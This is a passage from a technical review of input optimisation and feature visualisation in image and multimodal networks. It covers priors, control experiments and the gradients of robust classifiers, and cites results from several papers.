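Pattichis and colleagues inverted the simpler networks layer by layer, starting with the softmax. Probabilities determine the raw scores only up to a shared constant, so they made the scores average zero. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument relies on the same free constant. Pattichis and colleagues also discarded a layer's smallest singular values whenever its condition number exceeded a limit such as 100. This makes the inversion stable but only approximate, which is another reason to check the result.

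If you need a guarantee that the search converges, *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* describes an alternative that treats every layer's activations as unknowns alongside the input. Its convergence proof does not require differentiable activation functions.

### A target met by a poor input

In *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, Park (2025) ran the test on models that connect text with images or sound, including BLIP, which writes captions for images. The target was the caption "a red apple on a wooden table", and the objective was the cross-entropy between that caption and the model's output, with no penalty for implausible images. The run started from random pixels, which BLIP first described as a television screen with a red background. By step 100, BLIP produced the target caption, and it still did at step 10,000, but the image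 looked nothing like an apple on a table.

CLIPScore, which uses another model to measure how well an image fits a caption, barely changed. For targets describing a simple object, it rose from 0.2079 to 0.2165 over 1,000 steps. Park got a similar result with the speech recogniser Whisper. After 3,000 steps, Whisper transcribed the optimised sound as exactly the target phrase, but the reconstructed audio was noise.

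Park's experiment supports the claim that an unconstrained search can find an input that scores well with BLIP but isn't a picture of an apple. It doesn't establish Park's broader conclusion that BLIP cannot reconstruct visual content from text. The experiment had no image prior and no control network, so the failure could come from a lack of visual knowledge in BLIP, from the starting noise or from over-response.

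Two of Park's other runs began with a photograph that BLIP captioned as bananas on a wooden table. Both reached the target caption by step 100, but the photograph already showed the table, so half of the target was met from the start. In one of these runs, the caption had changed to "a red strawberry on a wooden table" by step 10,000. A possible cause is the optimiser, Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so keeps taking sizeable steps after the gradient has shrunk. Someone who saved only the last image would have recorded this run as a failure, although it had reached its target by step 100.

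### Controls

The easiest control is to log the outputs. When Park tried to recover text from the speech generator Chatterbox, the score for the recovered text was 0.7607 at step 0 and at every later check up to step 100. Either the input had hardly moved or it had not moved far enough to change the nearest words. Such a result is evidence about the search, but little evidence about the network. The log should include failed runs too, because readers can't judge how often the search failed from its successes alone.

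Running the optimisation from several starting points shows which parts of the recovered input the target determines. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* treats the results for one target as a distribution of inputs instead of a single answer. Patterns that recur across runs are unlikely to come from the starting noise, though they may still be grid patterns or over-response. Differences between runs are harder to interpret, because a network may respond to an ostrich on either side of the image.

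Randomising the network's weights tests whether the picture depends on training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this check for saliency maps, which mark the influential pixels of a given image. They randomised all the weights, the layers one after another from the output down, or a single layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the rank correlation between the signed maps dropped to about zero almost immediately, but visual inspection would have missed this because a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights.

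For representation matching, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) found in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* that photographs reconstructed from VGG19's activations were better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. At one deep layer, 100 iterations on the random network beat 2,000 on the trained one. They had selected the random weights layer by layer, keeping those that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, but purely random weights also gave a smaller reconstruction error than trained ones. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) suggests that training may discard information that classification does not need. A faithful reconstruction is therefore no evidence of learned features, because random filters also keep enough information to produce one.

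Class targets need a different comparison, because an untrained network's outputs don't correspond to real classes such as "ostrich". *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of the geometry of network activations, notes that selecting inputs by an untrained network's outputs would pick an arbitrary region of input space. It also found that its measurements varied strongly between untrained networks with different seeds. It is therefore more useful to compare how natural or object-like the images look, using several random networks. The scale of the weights and of the objective also matters, because a control that fails from bad scaling makes the trained network look better than it is. He et al. suspect that an earlier attempt to generate textures from a random VGG network returned white noise only because its weighting factors were badly scaled.

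*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Each recovered image gets a score. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. Each random network needs its own searches but no training.

Noise passes the randomised-weight check automatically, because two unrelated noise images are about as dissimilar as images can be. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved this for a common measure of image similarity in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One should therefore also compare runs on the trained network with each other. If they differ from each other as much as they differ from the random network's images, the check is uninformative. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising only some layers can leave much of the computation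 intact, particularly in networks with skip connections, so the control should randomise every layer. The result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of explanations for medical image classifiers, one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, while the overlap between the most important tenth of regions fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

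A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control than one with random weights, because it has been trained but the link between images and class names is gone. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they had memorised over 95% of the training labels, while their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. If a search for "ostrich" in such a network still produces an ostrich, the bird must come from the prior or the starting image. This control requires a full training run. Where that takes too much compute, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partly trained checkpoints among the alternatives, and these show when in training the recognisable features appear. Passing both the random-weight and the shuffled-label check is necessary but not sufficient, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), since a method can pass both and still be uninformative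 for the task at hand.

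## Choosing how much structure to impose on the input

*Feature Visualization* arranges priors by strength, from no prior at all to searching real photographs instead of optimising. Photographs are realistic, but if the dogs in them always appear on lawns, it is hard to tell which of the two the network responds to. Between these extremes, a stronger prior gives more realistic images but makes it harder to tell what came from the network.

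### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Most priors fit into one update rule, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, derive by treating the search as drawing samples from a probability distribution. Without the random noise that they add for variety, it is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

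Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the network's probability for the target, and $p(x)$ is the plausibility of the image regardless of the target. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero treats all images as equally plausible. Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values, which corresponds to a bell-shaped $p(x)$ centred on a blank image. The penalty moves every pixel value slightly towards that blank image at each step.

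The usual penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is total variation. In one common form it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

and each step subtracts a multiple of its gradient. In a 224-by-224 image, one straight edge between a black half and a white half costs 224, while a one-pixel black-and-white checkerboard costs 99,904. The penalty therefore acts mostly on speckle, but it also discourages fur and other real texture. Blurring the image before each step has a similar effect, since it shrinks each frequency by an amount that grows with the frequency. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better.

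With random shifts, rotations and scaling, the search maximises the average score over many altered copies of the image. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) gives the reasoning that a slightly altered copy of a bird image should still show a bird. Shifts of up to 16 pixels either way give 33 positions. For a linear score, averaging over them cuts the response to one-pixel stripes to 1/33 of its size but keeps about 96% of the response to a wave 200 pixels long. The images in *Feature Visualization* were optimised over 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%.

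### Fourier coordinates

The Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (how fine it is), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Instead of the pixels, one can optimise a list of wave coefficients $z$ and compute the image as

$$x = \mathcal F^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the weights $w$ are smaller for finer waves, commonly one divided by the frequency. If $g$ is the input gradient of the loss, the chain rule turns a descent step in $z$ into this change in the image:

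$$\Delta x = -\eta\,\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(w^2 \odot \mathcal F(g)\right)$$

The amplitude of a wave a hundred times finer therefore changes ten thousand times more slowly. But as long as no weight is zero, every image can still be represented by some $z$, and the gradient in $z$ is zero at exactly the same images as the gradient in pixels, so the minima are unchanged.

A two-pixel image shows the difference. Its only waves are the brightness $l = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and the contrast $h = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Let the network's output be $3x_1 - x_2$ and the target 10. Descent from a blank image in pixel coordinates ends at $(3, -1)$, where the pixels have opposite signs. Descent in brightness and contrast, with weights of 1 and 0.1, ends at about $(4.90, 4.71)$, which is nearly uniform and gives the same output. If the target also requires $x_1 - x_2 = 4$, only $(3,-1)$ satisfies both conditions.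 Both searches reach it, though the weighted one needs more steps.

In a deep network with many local minima, the weights can also change which minimum the search reaches. When Olah and colleagues turned off all other priors, Fourier coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, though their searches had not converged.

The frequency weights are essential. Zhu and Cangelosi say that optimising in the frequency domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their printed algorithm has no weights. Under plain gradient ascent, an unweighted Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so the search passes through the same images as in pixel space. Any suppression must come from the random transformations, the optimiser or weights in the code. Adam, for example, rescales each coordinate's steps separately, so a wave's speed becomes roughly proportional to $w$ instead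 of $w^2$.

One can also filter the gradient without changing the coordinates. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) divides the gradient's spectrum by frequency at every step. It works in the latent space of an image-generating diffusion model, where the variables are a compressed version of the image, and also applies total variation regularisation and random transformations there.

### Fixing the magnitudes

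A hard constraint does rule images out. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) introduced MACO, which fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the constrained images can still contain recognisable shapes. In the two-pixel example, the phases reduce to signs, so fixing the magnitudes at 6 for brightness and 0.6 for contrast would leave only four possible images and exclude $(3,-1)$.

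Fel and colleagues developed MACO because weighted Fourier coordinates failed on modern networks, no matter how many random transformations they added. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, images optimised for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG. The weighting slows the growth of high frequencies, but evidently it did not keep them out of the image for long enough.

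Other networks recognised MACO's images more often than images optimised in Fourier coordinates. Fel and colleagues optimised images for 500 classes on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned 64% to 96% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 25% to 61% of the Fourier images. In a study with 174 participants, people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and tried to choose the one that would activate a class more. Seeing MACO images at least doubled their odds of choosing correctly compared with seeing no optimised images. Seeing Fourier images gave no significant improvement.

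The constraint accounts for only part of this advantage. MACO also used random crops, covering about a quarter of the image on average, and added noise. In an ablation on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues measured the distance between the generated images and real ones of the same class in the network's own representation. With crops and noise, the distance was 618 for MACO, compared with 673 for the Fourier method with its usual transformations. Without any transformations, the distances were 707 and 736, and MACO was slightly worse on a second measure of realism. Removing the crops and noise also raised MACO's average class score from 5.05 to 11.7, so the more realistic images excited the class less. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

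### Summing images at many resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated images with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into 512 numbers, called an embedding, and gives matching pairs similar embeddings. It has no component for generating images. Fort and Whitaker optimised each image to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a description, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

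Fort and Whitaker built the image as a sum:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r$×$r$ colour image, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224, and the search changed all of them at once. The 1×1 component sets the overall colour, and the 224×224 component can change single pixels. The search took 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.2. At each step it scored 32 altered copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and overlaid with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.2. To leave room for the shifts, the search drew a 336×336 image and kept the central 224×224 pixels. It averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two open versions trained on other datasets, though one model was enough and the other two helped only marginally.

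In the three-image ablation, optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three-model average gave some structure but no coherent scene, and also adding the sum over resolutions gave a natural-looking picture. The power of the generated images fell with frequency at a slope of about −2 on logarithmic axes, as it does in photographs. The method could also recover a photograph's main contents and style from its embedding, which has about 300 times fewer numbers. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models gave particularly poor images for no obvious reason.

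Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why the sum prevents noise, but part of the explanation is that it makes coarse patterns change faster than fine ones, as Fourier coordinates do. With only the 1×1 and 224×224 components and no tanh, the 1×1 component receives the summed gradient of all 50,176 pixels. A uniform change in brightness therefore moves 50,177 times as fast as a one-pixel checkerboard, which only the 224×224 component can produce. The sum can still produce any image, because the 224×224 component can do so alone. The limit of 100 steps is therefore probably part of the prior, since a longer search would give fine patterns more time to grow.

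### What CLIP contributed and what the prior contributed

Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to recognise images contain rich knowledge of how to generate them. Alternatively, the prior may have made the generated images look natural.

The content must come from CLIP's response to the prompts. With the same prior, one prompt produced an image of an Icelandic eruption and another produced an image of Cambridge on a winter night. The prior is a sum of blank images at different resolutions, so it contains nothing specific to either scene.

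A high CLIP score alone doesn't explain why the picture looks natural, because pixel noise can also match the target embedding almost perfectly. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports a related result, in which gradient ascent through CLIP moved an image's embedding substantially while the image looked almost unchanged. In the update rule, CLIP supplies the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, and the sum over resolutions takes the place of $p(x)$.

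The natural power spectrum is also weak evidence about CLIP, because the method itself produces some decline in power. If you fill components of successively doubled resolution with random numbers of equal spread and add them up, the power of the sum falls at a slope of about −2 without any network. The exact slope depends on which resolutions you include.

Fort and Whitaker also steered the images with extra prompts. They subtracted 0.3 to 0.6 times the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP tends to give higher scores to images that contain the description as written text. The correction hides this tendency, which is itself a finding about what CLIP responds to. For some images they also added phrases such as "volumetric lighting", which make the result more attractive but less informative about the original target.

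This evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that CLIP's gradients contain a good deal of information about what scenes look like at large scales, and that a search over raw pixels produces fine patterns that obscure it. The evidence does not show that CLIP itself distinguishes natural images from unnatural ones. All three images in the ablation come from trained models, so the ablation shows that the prior is necessary but doesn't measure what training adds. Running the same settings on CLIP models with random weights would help measure that. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the method more modestly, to steer a search away from patterns that exploit one model and transfer poorly to others.

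### Searching a generator's latent space

Priors learned from real images are stronger still. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the 4,096 input values of an image generator $G$, a second frozen network. They maximised

$$\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen unit in the network under study and $y$ is the generator's input, or code. Backpropagation runs through the network, then the image, then the generator, and the update changes only the code. They also clipped each code value to a range typical of real photographs. The search can therefore return only images that the generator can draw, and it had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs.

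This prior, unlike the sum over resolutions, could contain whole objects. Fel and colleagues argue that nobody can separate such a generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the copies into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the copies for the third. With the same generator, the normal classes gave mostly coherent, naturally coloured and sharp images, and the altered classes gave cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones. The generator evidently did not impose its own layout, colours or sharpness. The experiment is less informative about object shapes, since both versions of each class contained the same objects.

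The generator had been trained to invert the features of CaffeNet, and it produced the best images for that network. Images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, although the ResNet was more accurate than GoogLeNet. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the difference in architecture and weaker gradients in deeper networks may be causes. In either case, a poor image from a generator search is not good evidence that a network has learned less. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

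A search with a strong prior can still produce surprising results. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes using a generator to search for images that a captioning model would describe as a bird sitting on a branch. The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the model still described one. This second test makes the case convincing because it does not depend on the generator.

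*VITAL* (2025) instead optimises the image so that the distribution of its activations matches that of real images. In two user studies, its images were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. But because the match is part of the objective, natural-looking activations aren't independent evidence that the network processes the image normally.

### Runs with rising prior strength

No single prior gives a neutral result, so it is more informative to run the same target at several prior strengths and find the strengths at which structure appears.

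| Prior | What it changes in the search | Does it rule images out? | What it can add to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour penalty | The objective | No, but rough images cost more | Smooth areas |
| Random shifts and scaling | The copies that the network receives | No | Patterns that survive small movements |
| Weighted Fourier coordinates | The speed of each frequency | No | A natural balance of coarse and fine detail |
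| Sum over resolutions | The speed of each scale | No | The same |
| Fixed magnitudes (MACO) | The variables, which are now only phases | Yes | An average photograph's spectrum |
| Image generator | The variables, which are now a code | Yes | Objects, textures and layouts from its training data |

*Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph instead of noise, compared pixel coordinates, Fourier coordinates and MACO on the same target. Pixel coordinates gave adversarial noise, while the other two gave meaningful changes. The MACO images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier ones, perhaps because the constraint was too tight for that task. Different kinds of prior therefore don't form a strict order, and varying the strength of one kind gives a cleaner comparison. Frequency weights of the form $w = 1/\text{frequency}^{\alpha}$ are convenient for this.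 With plain gradient descent, $\alpha = 0$ is the ordinary pixel search, and larger values make fine detail develop more slowly.

1. Fix the target, the starting inputs and the number of steps, and decide what counts as structure. For example, a separate classifier might have to name the class in at least half of the runs.
2. Run the search from several starts at $\alpha = 0$, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Then add random shifts, then fixed magnitudes, and use a generator only at the end.
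3. At each strength, record whether structure appears and how well the input meets the target. As MACO's ablation showed, a more realistic image may excite the class less.
4. Note the weakest prior at which structure appears.
5. Repeat the whole series on the random-weight and shuffled-label controls.
6. Run each prior once with an empty target, to see what it produces when the objective specifies no content.

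Step 6 can be done with the method in *Back to the Baseline*, where Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used MACO to find an image that sets all the features in a network's second-to-last layer to zero. They wanted a neutral filler for testing other explanation methods, but the image also shows what MACO produces without a target class.

Any prior that works as a penalty needs separate settings for the controls. *Feature Accentuation* used a penalty to keep the image close to the starting photograph. The useful range of strengths varied little between images but considerably between InceptionV1 and VGG11. With the strength fixed, randomising more layers made the penalty dominate until the image stopped changing. One remedy is to measure how far the image moves in each network under a very weak and a very strong penalty, then choose the strength for each that gives the same fraction of that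 range.

Suppose optimising through the trained network produces feathers at $\alpha = 0.5$, while the controls produce only noise or vague blobs at every strength. The feathers then depend on training, since the prior was weak and the controls had it too. Feathers that appear only with a generator are weaker evidence, even if the controls produce none, because the generator may have completed an ostrich from a few cues such as colour and texture.

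## What images recovered from ordinary and robust classifiers look like

The priors described so far change the search, but researchers can instead change how they train the network and then search over raw pixels without a prior. In 2019, a group at MIT reported in two papers that this search produced recognisable objects in classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but noise or hardly any visible change in ordinary classifiers. Later studies explained much of this difference and found its limits.

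### How adversarial training changes the gradient

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss within a small distance of each labelled image $(x, y)$, instead of the loss at the image itself:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Finding the inner maximum is itself an input optimisation. For each training image, the algorithm holds the current weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss. If a step takes the image further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the algorithm moves it back to that distance. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The algorithm then updates the weights using the altered image and the original label. For ImageNet photographs, the MIT group used $\varepsilon = 3$ and seven inner steps. A change of size 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of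 a 224-by-224 colour image, shifts each value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the linear example with output $a + 10b$, the smooth pattern $a$ accounted for 99% of the output's variance on real images. The worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes a linear output by $\varepsilon$ times the length of its gradient, so here the output changes by $\sqrt{101}\,\varepsilon \approx 10\varepsilon$. Setting the weight on the fine pattern $b$ to zero reduces this change to $\varepsilon$ and loses only 1% of the variance. Adversarial training will therefore tend to remove $b$, even if $b$ is of some use for the task. A search through the new network from a blank image reaches the target of 10 at $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, which is a purely smooth pattern.

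### Matching and maximising without a prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50. They worked mainly with Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, and repeated the main experiments on the full dataset. The attacks in this table could change each image by up to 3:

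| Network | Restricted ImageNet | Same, under attack | ImageNet | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The first experiment recorded the activations that a target photograph caused in the second-to-last layer, then adjusted an unrelated photograph, or noise, over 10,000 steps to match them. In the ordinary network, the search came close to the target activations, but the final image often still looked like the starting photograph. The robust network produced final images that resembled the target from different starting images.

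Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from its starting image. The search found a close match within a short distance on the ordinary network, but on the robust network it needed a limit much larger than the 3 units used in training. This resistance beyond the training limit would follow automatically in a linear network, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but in a deep network it is an empirical finding. It matters for the test because a search for an ostrich travels much further than any training perturbation.

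The second experiment optimised images for 200 steps to maximise the activation of single units in the same layer. In the ordinary network, the results mostly resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. In the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues also edited photographs this way, stopping as soon as the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer. This added stripes, for example, and kept the rest of the picture.

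The single-unit results are better evidence of learned features than faithful reconstructions are, since the VGG19 experiments got a faithful reconstruction even from random weights. The same caution applies to Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the robust network could reconstruct images from classes outside its training set and even structured random patterns. They take this as a sign that its features are general, but it could also mean that the layer discards little.

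Engstrom and colleagues argue that images recovered without a prior depend on the model alone. That is true of the robust model, but adversarial training acts as the prior instead, as their title suggests. The images reflect a network whose ImageNet accuracy is 18 percentage points lower than the ordinary one's and which may rely on different features, so they can't establish which features an ordinary classifier uses.

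Engstrom and colleagues found that images optimised to activate units in an ordinary VGG16 were hard to recognise, even with random shifts and rotations. MACO and the sum over resolutions have since produced recognisable images from networks trained without adversarial examples, so robust training is not the only way to get them.

### One robust classifier as an image generator

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same method to try to generate realistic images. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each class's training images, shrunk to a quarter of their full width and height, and drew a random seed image from it. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for that class, keeping the image within a distance of 40 from the seed. The resulting images were varied and often realistic, although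 the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

Part of each picture came from the seed, which already had the typical colours and coarse layout of its class. But Santurkar and colleagues also optimised photographs of one class towards another, and turned rough sketches of animals into more realistic pictures. In both cases, the optimisation added detail that the starting image lacked.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the images they generated using a robust classifier with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On ImageNet, their images had the better Inception Score, 259.0 against 233.1, while real photographs scored 331.9. This score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. BigGAN did far better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images, scoring 7.4 against 36.0 (lower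 is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers and make them confident too. Recognition by a second classifier is therefore weaker evidence of realism than it seems.

The method was also better at adding plausible detail than correct detail. Santurkar and colleagues shrank photographs to an eighth of their size, then used the method to enlarge them. The results looked much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. But their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original pixels, was only slightly higher, at 21.53 compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation.

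One of their failures involved a classifier trained only to tell horses from zebras, using perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value instead of on the overall size. Optimising a zebra photograph towards "horse" did not produce a plausible horse, and the network appeared to associate horses with blue sky. This failure is useful for diagnosis because it exposed a shortcut based on the background and shows that a robust network need not rely on the object itself.

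*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steered a diffusion model with a robust classifier's gradients, which produced better images than an ordinary classifier's gradients did. *MAGIC* (2022) reduced the accuracy lost to robust training by using smaller perturbations. Its "quasi-robust" classifier kept a high accuracy and could still generate images, and its gradients became more structured as the perturbation limit grew.

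### Smoothing instead of adversarial training

The MIT results left open whether the recognisable images came from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which needs no adversarial examples. A smoothed classifier averages a network's class probabilities over many noisy copies of the input:

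$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+n)\big]$$

This averaging comes with a guarantee. If the most likely class has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, no change to the image smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

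Smoothing also removes misleading ripples from the gradient. In the earlier example $\sin x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies each wave $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $\sigma = 0.01$, this factor is 0.99995 for the main wave and $e^{-50}$ for the ripple, so the ripple almost disappears from both the function and its derivative.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 that had been trained on images with random noise added. They started from a photograph and took 300 steps towards a chosen class, staying within a distance of 40 from the photograph and averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the current image at each step. The results resembled the chosen class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network produced grainy versions of the starting photograph. Adding adversarial training to the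 smoothed network made little visible difference.

They called this property perceptually aligned gradients, by which they meant that following the gradient step by step produces an image that resembles the target class. Other researchers use the term for a single gradient that looks like features of the class.

The images were far from perfect. One generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. More noise helped. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the search scattered features of the class across the picture, while at $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce a single object. Kaur and colleagues judged these results by eye.

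The classifier under study averages over noisy copies of an image when it makes predictions, so averaging over them during the search is part of the network. It would count as a prior if the classifier normally made its predictions from single clean images. However, the search maximised the average raw score, while the classifier averages probabilities. Optimising the averaged probability gave less convincing images.

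*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) later gave theoretical support. It derives a gradient-alignment objective from the loss for training with Gaussian noise and connects that objective to Kaur and colleagues' result.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Srinivas and colleagues assume that real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, a curved surface called the data manifold that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Turning a bird's head slightly moves an image along the surface, while adding speckle moves it off. At an image $x$, let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a small change that runs along the surface. The part of a random change $u$ that leaves the surface is then $u_{\text{off}} = (I - P)u$.

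One can then ask how much of the network's response to random changes comes from the off-manifold part, and how much of its gradient points off the manifold:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

For very small changes, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are equal. The response $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is then approximately $\nabla f(x)^{T}u$. If each component of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared response is $\sigma^2\|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2$ in the numerator of $\rho_1$ and $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ in the denominator. The variance cancels, which leaves $\rho_2$. The gradient therefore lies along the manifold exactly when small changes off the manifold do not affect the output. In the linear example, if $b$ is the direction off the manifold, the gradient $(1, 10)$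 gives $\rho_2 = 100/101$, or about 99%, and the gradient $(1, 0)$ gives zero.

Lying along the manifold is not quite enough, because a change of background also leads from one real image to another. Srinivas and colleagues deal with this by considering the best possible classifier, for which

$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

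If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same amount to $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$ for every class, so its contribution cancels, just as a function shared by all class scores did. The remaining gradient lies in the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they are confined to those parts.

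A small experiment supports this. The letter A was placed above or below handwritten digits, so that it carried no information about the class. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

It is less obvious why robust training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular, since most methods treat all directions alike. Their informal argument uses a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

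$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|P\nabla f\|^2 + \lambda\|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2$$

Reducing a classifier's on-manifold sensitivity lowers its accuracy, because it has to respond to the changes that turn a cat into a dog. Reducing its off-manifold sensitivity has little effect on accuracy, because the training images do not vary in those directions. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first, though Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this for deep networks.

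### Too much robustness

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with networks trained to many levels of robustness. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it, with 128 numbers for the 3,072 values of each image. They then compared each classifier's input gradients with an estimate of $\nabla \log p(x)$ from a diffusion model, using a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The pattern was the same for gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training:

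| Robustness | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Normal | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Low | About the same | Still good | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity also rose with robustness and then fell in the excessively robust networks. Making a network more robust therefore makes the test more informative only up to a point. Past that point, the network stops responding to differences between the classes themselves. If a network produces poor images and its accuracy has dropped steeply, excessive robustness may be the cause.

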